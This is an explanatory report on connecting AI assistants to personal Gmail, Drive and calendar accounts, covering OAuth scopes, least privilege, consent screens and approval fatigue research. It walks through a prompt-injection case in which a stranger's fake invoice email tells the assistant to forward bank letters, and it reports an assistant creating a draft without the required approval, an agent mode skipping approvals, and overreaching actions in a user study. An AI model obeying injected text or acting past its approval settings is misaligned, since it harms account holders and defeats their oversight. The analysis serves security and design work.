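# Delegated access to personal accounts and consent to AI assistants

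## What connecting an assistant to an account involves

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out requests written in everyday language. Several widely used assistants, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can also work inside a person's email, documents and calendar. The person connects an account by signing in and agreeing to a list of permissions. The company that stores the account records this agreement, called a grant. The grant gives the assistant standing access, which means it can use the account in later conversations without a new sign-in, often until someone revokes the grant.

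An old test in computer security is whether a program has more access than its job requires. For a payroll program, the answer is fairly stable because the job changes little. An assistant's job changes with every request, but the access it has been granted stays the same. It is therefore an open question whether anyone can limit an assistant to the least access each task needs, and how an account holder, a regulator or a researcher would check.

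For example, Maya might connect an assistant to a Gmail account containing 40,000 emails, then ask it to find the plumber's invoice and reply that she will pay on Friday. The task involves one thread, one recipient and one message. The assistant does not need access to her calendar or other correspondence, or permission to delete anything. It does not need to move money either, since Maya will make the payment herself.

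### The parties, and what each can see

Maya is the account holder. Google is the account host, which stores her mail and answers requests for it. The assistant provider is the company that runs the assistant, such as Anthropic for Claude or OpenAI for ChatGPT. The plumber is a correspondent, as is everyone else whose messages, invitations or shared files are in her account.

Maya sees her request, the answer, and any prompt asking her to confirm a step. She sees less of what the assistant read while working on the request. Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude's answers cite the emails, events or documents they draw on. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini's task feature lists the files it read or changed. These lists help, but the assistant may have opened more than the sources it used for an answer.

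Google, which hosts Maya's account, can see that a program with her permission searched for certain words and then fetched a certain thread. It does not see what Maya typed to Claude or ChatGPT, so it has little basis for judging whether the fetch served her purpose. Google decides which permissions an outside program can request, and Maya can disconnect the program through her Google account settings or the assistant's own menus.

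The assistant provider has both the sentence Maya typed and whatever Google sent back. Its software determines which searches to run and when to stop for confirmation. The provider also holds a copy of the mail. Anthropic, for example, stores retrieved data on its own servers with the chat until the user deletes that chat. Some of the content can also leave the provider's servers. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may use information from connected apps when it writes web search queries.

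Correspondents see almost nothing of this arrangement. The plumber gets a reply from Maya's address and probably cannot tell that a program wrote it. Nobody asked the plumber for consent, and no setting lets the plumber opt out. Correspondents do control the text of the messages they send, which the assistant may later read.

If Maya uses Gemini, Google is both host and provider. It can see the request and the mail together, so it can better check the assistant, but outsiders have less to compare. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* describes deriving insights about the account holder, their relationships and "people in your world". It also states that Gemini will have access to data added to the connected apps in future, so Maya's decision to connect her mailbox also covers emails she has not yet received.

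A work account also involves the employer's administrator. Anthropic lets organisations choose whether each of a connector's tools runs freely, needs approval or is blocked. Maya's account is personal, so it has no administrator to set these limits.

### What current assistants read and do

For most of its life, Claude's Gmail connection could not send email. Anthropic's 2025 page *Claude for Gmail* listed searching, reading, drafting and inbox management. *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that sending and replying were added in August 2026. This is a bigger change than it may sound, because a bad draft stays in a folder until its owner looks at it, while a bad email that has been sent is already in someone else's inbox.

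Claude can now send, reply to and forward email. It can also create, change and delete calendar events, and share, move or trash files in Google Drive. By default, Claude asks the user before each of these emails and file changes. In Auto mode, it can proceed without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Schoon's news article *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* noted that a reply could go out "sight-unseen", although the user still has to request it.

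Anthropic's rule is that Claude opens connected data only when the user asks for something that requires it, and then retrieves the minimum needed. The company names one exception, a meetings tool in beta that uses the calendar connection. Retrieving the minimum is a promise about how Claude behaves, since Maya's grant would allow it to read much more. She can't easily tell whether a given search was as narrow as it could have been.

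ChatGPT has similar reach. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT requests a single Gmail permission that covers reading, composing and sending, and everything else except permanently deleting messages without going through the trash. Eligible users can also set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, without a fresh request, and can set conditions on the sender or subject line. OpenAI lets the task use access the account holder has already authorised. ChatGPT can also use connected data to suggest prompts before the user types anything.

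OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse prepared a daily set of summaries overnight. It could read Gmail and Google Calendar in the background only after the user turned on a separate setting, "Allow proactive activity", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*. The company retired Pulse in 2026 in favour of scheduled tasks, which start with a user's request.

Google's products range from access on request to scheduled recurring tasks. In an ordinary Gemini chat, according to Google, the user has to ask for Gmail, Drive or Calendar explicitly in every new conversation, but not for follow-up questions in the same chat. Tasks in Gemini started in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, took its present name in October and became free in six countries on 17 November, as Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*. Its app connections are off by default. Once they are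 on, a user can schedule recurring work. The sample instruction in Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* has Gemini scan the inbox every Monday at nine, recap the week and block out time in the calendar.

Google designed the feature to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data or buys anything. But Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline when a schedule runs may not be able to stop an unintended action.

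Gemini's Daily Brief involves the least asking. Every morning it summarises what it finds in Gmail, Google Calendar and past chats. Once eligible users have connected Google Workspace (the family of services that includes Gmail) and turned on Gemini's memory, the brief runs automatically until they turn it off. It began as a paid feature, and 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* reports that Google has extended it to free accounts there. Someone like Maya could connect Gmail to ask about one invoice and find that Gemini now goes through her inbox daily.

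Google assures users of Tasks that Gemini does not read email "indiscriminately" and works under their direction. In *Daily Brief*, it advertises that Gemini "proactively tracks your calendar and inbox". The two statements are about different features, and they are compatible if leaving a setting on counts as giving direction, though that seems a generous reading of the word. Whether an assistant reads on request or unprompted depends largely on product settings, which can change while the connection to the mailbox stays the same.

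### Three acts that people call consent

When a provider says that a user has consented, it may mean any of three things.

A user grants an assistant access by connecting the account. This happens once, usually on a sign-in screen run by the account's host, and determines what the assistant can reach. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without handing over a password. The permissions shown on the screen are called scopes.

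A user who approves an action agrees to one proposed step, such as sending a reply to a plumber. The user does this in the assistant's own interface while the assistant is working. ChatGPT users can choose how often it asks for approval. OpenAI's options include asking before reading or changing anything, asking only before changes, and automatically approving actions the system rates as low-risk. Some apps and accounts also have an option to allow everything.

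Consent to data use covers how long the provider keeps the mail and whether it uses the mail to build the assistant's memory of the user or to train future models. These choices are mostly in general account settings, separate from the sign-in screen and the approval prompts.

OpenAI distinguishes access, permission settings and data controls more clearly than most companies do. It explains that changing an app's permission setting only changes when ChatGPT needs the user's approval to use access it already has. To remove that access, the user has to disconnect the app. Memory, retention and training have separate controls. The name "app permissions" is confusing because it sounds as if the setting governs access.

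Suppose Maya connected Gmail in March and now, in December, picks the option that lets ChatGPT read freely but requires it to ask before making changes. ChatGPT will search through her 40,000 emails without asking and prompt her only before sending the reply. Her decision in March gave ChatGPT access to those emails, but did not settle whether it would ask before reading them. Pressing "allow" on the reply does not indicate whether OpenAI may keep the plumber's thread. If she refuses, the reply stays unsent, but ChatGPT has already read the invoice and can still open the rest of her mail tomorrow.

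Academic usage differs slightly from this. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define a grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority under stated conditions, where authority covers everything the assistant may access and every effect it may produce. An approval either permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. In the ChatGPT settings above, approvals only permit sensitive operations, since the grant was wide from the start and the prompts restrict its use.

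### Maya's request in the language of computer security

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting assistants to other services. A service that follows it, called an MCP server, offers the assistant a fixed list of tools. Each tool is a named operation with blanks to fill in, such as a search term or the text of a reply. The language model picks a tool and fills in the blanks, and the server carries out the operation. Claude connects to Gmail this way, and *Gmail*, the connector's entry in Anthropic's directory, lists 24 tools.

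Maya's task needs three of the 24 tools: one to search threads, one to open a thread and one to reply. The other 21 include tools that forward messages, move threads to the trash, mark mail as spam and create filters, which keep sorting incoming mail after the conversation ends.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Giving an assistant excess authority, meaning authority that its task does not need, violates the principle.

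Counting tools understates Maya's problem, because most of the excess access lies in the emails and recipients that the three tools she needs can reach. Anthropic lets individual users switch off tools from the chat, but if she switched off the 21 she does not need, the search tool would still cover all 40,000 emails, the reading tool could still open any thread, and the reply tool could still answer anyone who had ever written to her. The permission recorded at Google would also remain as broad as before, since she would have restricted only what Claude can call.

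The least privilege for this task is also hard to define in advance. The task needs one thread, but nobody can identify that thread until the assistant has searched for it. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic difficulty with agents, because the plan is incomplete when the user hands over authority, so the grant has to let the agent find what it needs and still limit the actions that follow. Different plans can also produce the same reply while exposing different amounts of Maya's mail. The assistant could look at senders and subject lines and open the one likely thread, or it could open every message that mentions a plumber, which would expose far more.

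Excess authority becomes dangerous when someone else can use it. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its access on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy, a programmer who in 1988 described a compiler with permission to write to its system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

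Workplace assistants have part of this problem by design. When an administrator attaches a shared connector to a chat channel, Claude uses the account the administrator set up, whoever is asking. It can therefore summarise a document for an employee whose own account cannot open it. No one has tricked the assistant, and Anthropic documents the behaviour openly, but the employee benefits from access that belongs to another account. Anthropic does not let people in a channel use someone else's personal connector, such as Maya's.

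An outsider can still exploit a personal connection through prompt injection, which is text in an email, file or web page that an assistant wrongly follows as an instruction. This text may be invisible to the human reader. A language model receives its user's request and the retrieved mail as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry the user's authority. Google lists possible results for its own product, including an agent posting private information from a user's documents on a public website or sending the user's emails to an external service.

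The attacker needs only Maya's address. A stranger sends her a message with the subject line "plumber invoice" and an instruction to forward her bank letters. Maya's request to the assistant brings up this message along with the real one. If the assistant obeys the instruction, it is a confused deputy, because it uses its access to the mailbox on behalf of a stranger who has none. The harm depends heavily on how much authority the assistant has beyond what the task requires. An assistant that could only reply in the plumber's thread could not forward the letters. An assistant with the full set of tools, and with approvals switched off, could forward them under a valid grant, and Google would receive a properly authorised request. The assistant could still reply to the plumber as Maya asked, leaving her no reason to suspect anything.

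## How OAuth grants access and what its scopes can express

Before OAuth, Maya would have connected a service to her mailbox by giving it her Gmail password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this. The service had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could do anything Maya could do. She could not cut off one service without changing the password, which cut off all of them. A break-in at any service exposed her whole account, along with any other account where she had reused the password.

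OAuth replaces the password with a credential that the account host issues to one service for a limited set of operations. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. Version 2.1, still a draft in October 2026, combines 2.0 with later security fixes and drops features that proved unsafe.

### From one click to standing access

Suppose Maya clicks a button in her assistant to connect Gmail. In OAuth's terms, she is the resource owner and the assistant provider is the client. Google runs both the authorization server, which requests her consent and issues credentials, and the resource server, which holds her mail.

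1. The provider's server generates a long random secret, the code verifier, and keeps it. It also computes a hash of the secret, the code challenge. Computing the hash is easy, but nobody can feasibly work back from it to the secret.
2. The provider sends Maya's browser to Google with the code challenge, the provider's identifier, the scopes it wants and the address to which Google should return her.
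3. Google signs Maya in and shows her a consent screen. The provider never sees her password.
4. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the provider with a single-use authorization code. The draft recommends that the code expire within ten minutes.
5. The provider's server sends the code and the original secret straight to Google, bypassing the browser. Google hashes the secret and checks that the result matches the challenge from step 2.
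6. If it matches, Google returns an access token and, optionally, a refresh token.

The exchange of secret and hash is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and the formula is challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)). The authorization code passes through the browser, where an attacker might copy it, but with PKCE the attacker cannot redeem the code without the secret verifier. OAuth 2.1 requires PKCE in nearly all cases. PKCE protects the delivery of the grant but does not limit what the grant permits.

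The consent screen in step 3 describes the scopes in ordinary language. In an example from Google, the line for a script that requests read-only access to spreadsheets is "View your Google Spreadsheets". Google's description of a common Gmail scope begins "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". The screen does not mention the plumber, because the scope request has no field for a task. Maya may not have a task in mind yet when she connects the account.

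An access token is a string that the assistant's provider attaches to each request for data. The provider cannot expect to be able to read it. To Google, the token is either a reference to a stored record or a signed package that contains the authorization itself. Such a package typically names the issuer, the account, the server that may accept the token, the expiry time and the access allowed. The sample token in the OAuth 2.1 draft lasts one hour. Anyone who obtains a plain "bearer" token can use it, so Hardt and colleagues recommend binding tokens to a secret that the client must prove it knows.

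An hour of access would be enough for Maya's errand, but because of the refresh token, her one click grants ongoing access. When the access token expires, the provider presents the refresh token to Google and receives a new access token without any action from Maya. The account host decides how long the refresh token lasts. One example policy in the draft extends its life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days, so an assistant with a weekly scheduled task could keep its access indefinitely.

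Microsoft lists standing access as a separate permission, `offline_access`, with the label "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Nylas, which sells software for connecting apps to mailboxes, warns developers that without this permission the access token expires after about 60 to 90 minutes and cannot be renewed. Microsoft's authentication library requests `offline_access` by default, so an app can ask for standing access without its developer having decided that it needs any.

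Refresh tokens could also help with least privilege. OAuth lets a client use one to request an access token with a narrower scope than the original grant, so an assistant with permission to read and send mail could use a read-only token while it searches. If that token leaked, the thief could not send mail. The assistant's provider could still request a token with the wider scope later under the same grant.

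### What the main scopes allow

OAuth itself defines no scopes. Each account host defines its own and enforces them on its servers. The table below pairs the main scopes for Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar with their approximate equivalents in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach data in Microsoft accounts. It draws on Google's list for Gmail, Microsoft's permissions reference and, for Google Calendar and the basic Outlook mail permissions, Nylas.

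| Activity | Google scope | Nearest Microsoft Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | `gmail.readonly`: view messages and settings. `gmail.metadata`: view labels and headers without the message body | `Mail.Read`: read messages |
| Send mail | `gmail.send`: send messages. `gmail.compose`: manage drafts and send messages | `Mail.Send`: send messages |
| Read, send and reorganise mail | `gmail.modify`: read, write and send, without permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. The full-mailbox scope adds that deletion | `Mail.ReadWrite`: change or delete messages. An app adds `Mail.Send` for sending |
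| Manage labels or folders | `gmail.labels`: see and edit labels | `MailboxFolder.ReadWrite`: read and change folders |
| Change mail settings | `gmail.settings.basic`: change settings and filters | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`: change mailbox settings |
| Use chosen files | `drive.file`: create files, and change existing ones that the user opens with the app or picks for it | `Files.ReadWrite.Selected`: read and change files the user selects, for several hours |
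| Read files generally | `drive.readonly`: read all Drive files | `Files.Read`: read the user's files. `Files.Read.All`: read every file the user can access |
| Change files generally | `drive`: read and change all Drive files | `Files.ReadWrite`: full access to the user's files. `Files.ReadWrite.All`: full access to every file the user can access |
| Use the calendar | `calendar`: read and change calendars. `calendar.events`: read and change events | `Calendars.ReadWrite`: read, create, change and delete events. `Calendars.Read`: read events. `Calendars.ReadBasic`: read events without body text or attachments |

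The table's scope for chosen files, `drive.file`, comes closest to least privilege. *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a discussion on the forum for the file-copying tool rclone, quotes Google's description of the scope as covering existing files that the user opens with the app or shares through a file picker. If Maya wanted help with one spreadsheet, she could grant access to just that file by picking it, without exposing the rest of her Drive.

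Microsoft's counterpart adds a time limit of several hours, but it is much less useful to an assistant. It is still in preview and works only with work or school accounts. Microsoft also restricts it to a feature for opening files from Office 365 and tells developers not to use it for calling Graph directly. Another permission, `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected`, covers files that someone has explicitly assigned to the app, and it needs an administrator's consent. On a personal Microsoft account, an app can ask for `Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder`, which confines it to a folder of its own, so it can't reach documents stored elsewhere.

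Gmail has some narrow scopes too. Four of its 14 apply only while the user is using a Gmail add-on, a small program that runs inside Gmail. They suit a button that summarises the message on screen, but an assistant that works from its own app or overnight cannot rely on them.

### The smallest grant for Maya's reply

Maya's assistant has to find the invoice, read it and answer it. The smallest set of scopes that reliably allows this is `gmail.readonly` with `gmail.send` at Google, and `Mail.Read` with `Mail.Send` at Microsoft. She doesn't need to grant `offline_access` if the assistant finishes while she waits.

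Replacing `gmail.readonly` with `gmail.metadata` might work if the plumber put "invoice" in the subject line, but the assistant could not open the message to check that it was the right bill. The `gmail.modify` scope would be enough by itself, and its description matches the single permission that Notebookcheck reported ChatGPT requesting. However, that scope also lets the assistant rearrange and trash mail, which this task does not require.

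Even the smaller pair, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, would let the assistant:

- open any of the 40,000 emails, including bank letters and password-reset messages, and view the mailbox settings
- open mail that arrives after the plumber has had his answer, for as long as the grant lasts
- send any text to any address, any number of times
- copy the contents of any message into an email to a stranger.

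The last of these comes from combining the two scopes. Gmail has no separate permission for forwarding, because a program that can read one message and send another can already forward. So the fake-invoice attack described earlier would succeed against an assistant with the smallest workable set of scopes. However, the two scopes do not allow deleting mail or creating filters, so an attacker could not, for example, add a filter that hides the bank's warnings from Maya.

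She could reduce the risk further by granting only `gmail.readonly` and pasting the assistant's reply into Gmail herself. This would take her perhaps twenty seconds, and the assistant could not send anything through her mailbox even if someone misled it.

### What a scope leaves out

Maya's grant is a problem because a scope usually names an operation on a whole class of data. According to Microsoft's *permissions overview*, Graph permissions follow the pattern resource, operation, constraint, as in `Files.Read.All`. The constraint sometimes narrows the items covered, as `Selected` and `AppFolder` do for files. But none of Gmail's 14 scopes names a thread, a sender or a recipient.

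An OAuth scope is a string that the authorization server defines, so a host could in principle issue one meaning "reply in thread 5821". In practice, hosts publish short, fixed lists of scopes, which developers can program against and users can read on one screen.

Picking items one by one also works better for files than for mail, because a person who wants help with a document usually knows which one it is. Maya asked the assistant to find the invoice so that she wouldn't have to look for it, and selecting the email thread first would have meant doing half the work herself.

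Purpose is even harder to express in a scope. Per-file access to a spreadsheet lets an app correct a formula, but it also lets the app copy the whole sheet elsewhere. Google's developer policy does restrict purposes, for instance by barring developers from using Workspace data to train general AI models, but the access token works the same way whether or not the developer follows the policy.

### Asking for permissions in stages, or one by one

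With incremental consent, an app asks for each permission when a feature first needs it. Nylas reports that Google and Microsoft support this, and suggests requesting read access on the first day and send access when the user first clicks "send". In its policy, Google tells developers to ask in context where they can, and forbids them to "future proof" their access by requesting data for features they have not built.

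Someone who uses an assistant only to search mail would then never give it permission to send. Other users benefit less over time because permissions accumulate. After Maya's first reply, the assistant keeps `gmail.send` even in later conversations that involve no sending. The OAuth 2.1 draft lets the authorization server determine whether a new grant also includes scopes that the user approved earlier.

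Requesting permissions in stages also works poorly for scheduled tasks. In Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its products, a script running in the background cannot prompt the user for a missing permission, so it fails. Google therefore advises developers to obtain every permission when the user sets up the automation. The provider of an assistant that works overnight has the same reason to request every permission at the start.

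Granular consent lets users accept some of the requested scopes and refuse others. Google offers this on its consent screens for Apps Script, where a user can allow Calendar and refuse Gmail, and it expects scripts to handle partial consent. Microsoft's Graph reference shows whether an administrator must consent to each permission. Administrator consent gives an organisation some control, but it doesn't help Maya with her personal account.

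A user can only choose among the scopes that the developer requested. If an assistant requests `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, a granular consent screen lets Maya allow reading and refuse sending. If it requests `gmail.modify`, which covers both, she can only allow or refuse both together.

### Naming the server, or the exact transaction

Resource indicators are an OAuth extension that adds a `resource` parameter to the token request. The "resource" is a server, not an email or a file. The parameter limits where the token works, but not what it allows there, so a dishonest server that receives a token cannot use it at another server. MCP requires clients to send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, which suggests that support is uneven.

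Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* argues that scopes are adequate for coarse, static requests but cannot express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A" or "read directory A and write file X". Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension standardised as RFC 9396, adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a structured description of the requested access. For a bank payment, this can include the amount, the currency and the payee's account number. The bank shows these details to the customer for consent and then enforces them.

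A mail version for Maya's reply might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "mail_thread",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "thread-5821"
  },
  {
    "type": "mail_reply",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "identifier": "thread-5821",
    "recipients": ["office@plumber.example"],
    "max_messages": 1,
    "purpose": "Confirm payment on Friday"
  }
]
```

The fields `type`, `actions` and `identifier` come from the standard. The account host would have to define the two mail types and the remaining fields. Reading and sending are in separate objects because a single object covers every combination of the values it lists. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" in one object requests all four combinations. A client that wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

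With this request, Google could mechanically check the thread, the recipient and the number of messages, so the injected instruction to forward bank letters would fail. Google could show Maya the `purpose` line, but to enforce it, Google would have to interpret the reply and judge whether it fits that purpose.

The assistant still has to search Maya's mailbox before it knows the thread's identifier, but RAR lets a client leave such a detail for the user to fill in during consent. In the standard's example, an app needs a medical record but doesn't know the record number, so the patient selects the record on the authorization server's screen. Maya would similarly pick the thread herself. The alternative is two grants, one for searching and one for replying, but the search grant would still expose much of her mailbox.

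RAR's flexibility creates work for the host, which has to define each type, design a way to display it and program its servers to enforce it. There is no general method for deciding whether one detailed request covers more access than another, because the meaning of the fields differs between services. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard also has no metadata describing the types, so clients depend on private agreements with each server. His draft would let clients look up the descriptions.

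RAR suits banking because a payment has a few fixed fields. For mail, an assistant provider cannot adopt it alone, because an authorization server must reject any type it does not recognise. Google's authorization guide for Gmail lists scopes but no RAR types, and Microsoft's Graph reference likewise lists named permissions. The standard therefore allows Maya's request above, but neither catalogue provides for it. PAUTH, a research proposal for task-scoped permission, addresses the same problem for assistants.

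### What MCP takes from OAuth

Many assistants reach accounts through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, so whoever runs the server is partly responsible for permissions. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July revision of the specification, builds on OAuth 2.1. The assistant's software acts as the OAuth client and the MCP server as the resource server. The user signs in through the same code flow with PKCE, and the client attaches an access token to every request.

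The MCP server must check that each token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. If an independent company runs an MCP server in front of Gmail, the server cannot relay the assistant's token to Google. It needs a separate Google credential, which creates two sets of permissions. The server might offer the assistant only a search tool and a reply tool while its Google credential covers far more.

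MCP also lets clients request permissions as they need them. When a client first connects without a token, the server can reply with the scopes the request requires. If the client later tries something its token does not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scopes, and the client can then ask the user for consent. The server may determine these scopes from the details of the request, so it could require different scopes for a reply and a new message.

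Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that asks for more access combines the new scopes with all those it requested before, so that it does not lose permissions it needs for other operations. The requested scopes therefore accumulate, as they do with incremental consent. The specification recommends, but does not require, asking for the least access necessary. If a server gives no guidance on scopes at the first connection, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to be minimal.

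Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification leaves the choice of scopes and the design of the authorization server to the people who build and run the servers. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the assistant should take their credentials from that machine instead of using the OAuth flow.

The July revision focused on a different risk. An assistant may be connected to dozens of servers, and a malicious one could collect a code or credential meant for another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, clients must now check the authorization server's identity when a response includes it, and the credentials that identify a client stay tied to the server that issued them. These rules make this kind of attack harder, but they don't reduce what the assistant can do at the intended server.

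### How well OAuth suits an assistant

With OAuth, Maya's assistant never learns her password, her second sign-in factor keeps working, and she can cut off one provider without disturbing the others. Google, Microsoft and MCP all build on OAuth, so a provider does not have to persuade each host to adopt something new. Scopes are also hard limits, and few other safeguards for assistants depend as little on the model's behaviour. An assistant with only `gmail.readonly` cannot send mail through Gmail, whatever its language model outputs, because Google's servers will reject the request.

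The main criticism of OAuth is that it relies on developers knowing in advance how their apps will behave. This can work well, as in Apps Script, where Google's software scans a script's code for the functions it calls and works out which scopes it needs, although it sometimes picks broader ones than necessary. There is no comparable way to scan an assistant, because its next action depends on what Maya types and what it finds in her mail.

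This criticism is right about items and recipients, but I think it is overstated about operations. A provider cannot know which thread Maya will need or whom she will want to answer, but it does know that its product searches, reads and sends, because it built a tool for each.

An ordinary email program has the same gap. It also needs access to the whole mailbox, and its developer can't predict which messages the user will open. Google's policy lists both email programs and apps that provide AI summaries among the approved uses of Gmail scopes. But in an email program, Maya clicks on the message and types the address herself, so she decides what the scope leaves unspecified. When she uses an assistant, a language model makes those decisions, based partly on text that strangers have sent her.

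## What people understand and decide when asked for permission

A consent screen or an approval prompt protects Maya only if she reads it, understands it and refuses when she should. Researchers tested how often phone users do this long before people connected AI assistants to their mailboxes.

### Evidence from phones and Google accounts

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions at installation, and users had to either accept them all or not install the app. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a lab. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

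Even an attentive user installing an app doesn't yet know when it will use a permission or why. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues had 36 people carry phones that recorded how apps used protected data, and then interviewed them. At least 80% would have preferred to block at least one request, and overall participants wanted to block more than a third of the requests, even though they had accepted the permissions behind them when they installed the apps.

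In 2015, Android 6 began asking for sensitive permissions, such as location, while the app was running, and let users withdraw them one at a time. Later versions added permission for a single use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, observe that smartphones have largely converged on asking at the moment of use. They think this suits phones because an app needs only a few protected resources. An assistant may need many pieces of data for one request, and asking about each would interrupt the user constantly.

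People also forget what they have connected to their online accounts. Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2022). They found that 89% recalled using their Google account to sign in to another service, and 52% remembered giving at least one outside app access. Google now offers line-by-line consent for some apps, which can improve the first decision but does little about connections the account holder has forgotten.

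### How current assistants ask

An assistant can ask for permission when the user connects the account, ask before each action, rely on a standing rule, or not ask at all. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found all four approaches among five commercial products they tested in late May and early June 2026. They connected Claude and ChatGPT to a Gmail account made for the experiment, then asked each to draft and send an email under every available setting. They also tested Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, which work on files on the user's computer, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser.

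In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. (OpenAI now offers the wider choice of settings described earlier.) In agent mode, the researchers found no permissions to set. ChatGPT opened Gmail through the remote browser without the approval it would have needed in a chat, so users had less protection in agent mode.

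Claude let users set a standing rule for each tool, choosing "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". When draft creation was set to "Needs approval", Claude still created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the step as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

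Someone who picks "Needs approval" will reasonably expect a prompt, even for something fairly harmless like the draft the researchers had requested. The only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely, so users had no way to require a prompt every time.

Automated review has since become more common. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. In this mode, a classifier model sorts actions into safe and risky. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another route. Codex has a similar option, which OpenAI calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That description is accurate in that the agent gains no new access, but the user, who used to be the reviewer, no longer sees most of the requests.

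Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems proposed by academic researchers, 12 of which reduce the user's work in setting permissions, for instance by accepting rules in everyday language. Five of those 12 don't ask the user for rules and instead predict a policy from the context, which usually includes the request. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial products generally allow this, although Claude Cowork sessions kept access to a folder and had no setting to withdraw it.

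### How carefully people approve

The best figures on how often people approve requests in daily use come from coding assistants, whose developers can count the prompts. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a careful person will approve nearly every request if nearly every request is routine. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they are willing to object when they have something substantial to read. However, people may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance.

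Anthropic commissioned an experiment to test whether people notice a dangerous request, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the prompt caused no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

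The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many of them. But fatigue can't explain all the approvals, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen little reason to protect a test environment that wasn't theirs.

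Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the comparison makes that product look better than it is if people take more care with their own files. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work because users chose their own mode.

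Many people avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of the active users of its command-line version have written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to let almost any program run. OpenAI describes the same habits among Codex users inside the company, where a sizable minority allow every command beginning with "python". OpenAI also warns that people may approve requests without fully understanding them because they lack expertise, are tired, or both.

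These figures may not apply to email. Maya can judge "Send this reply to the plumber?" far more easily than a programmer can judge a long shell command, and she would see fewer prompts in a day. But if the consequences of a prompt were equally hard to see, people with no technical background probably wouldn't do much better than programmers.

### Whether rules written in advance protect people

Standing rules seem a natural remedy for fatigue. Maya could decide once, while paying attention, that the assistant may never delete mail, and software would apply the rule every time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules work for people outside the software industry.

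The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had requested. The overreach included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every participant saw the same plain-language description of each action, with details such as the recipient or the price.

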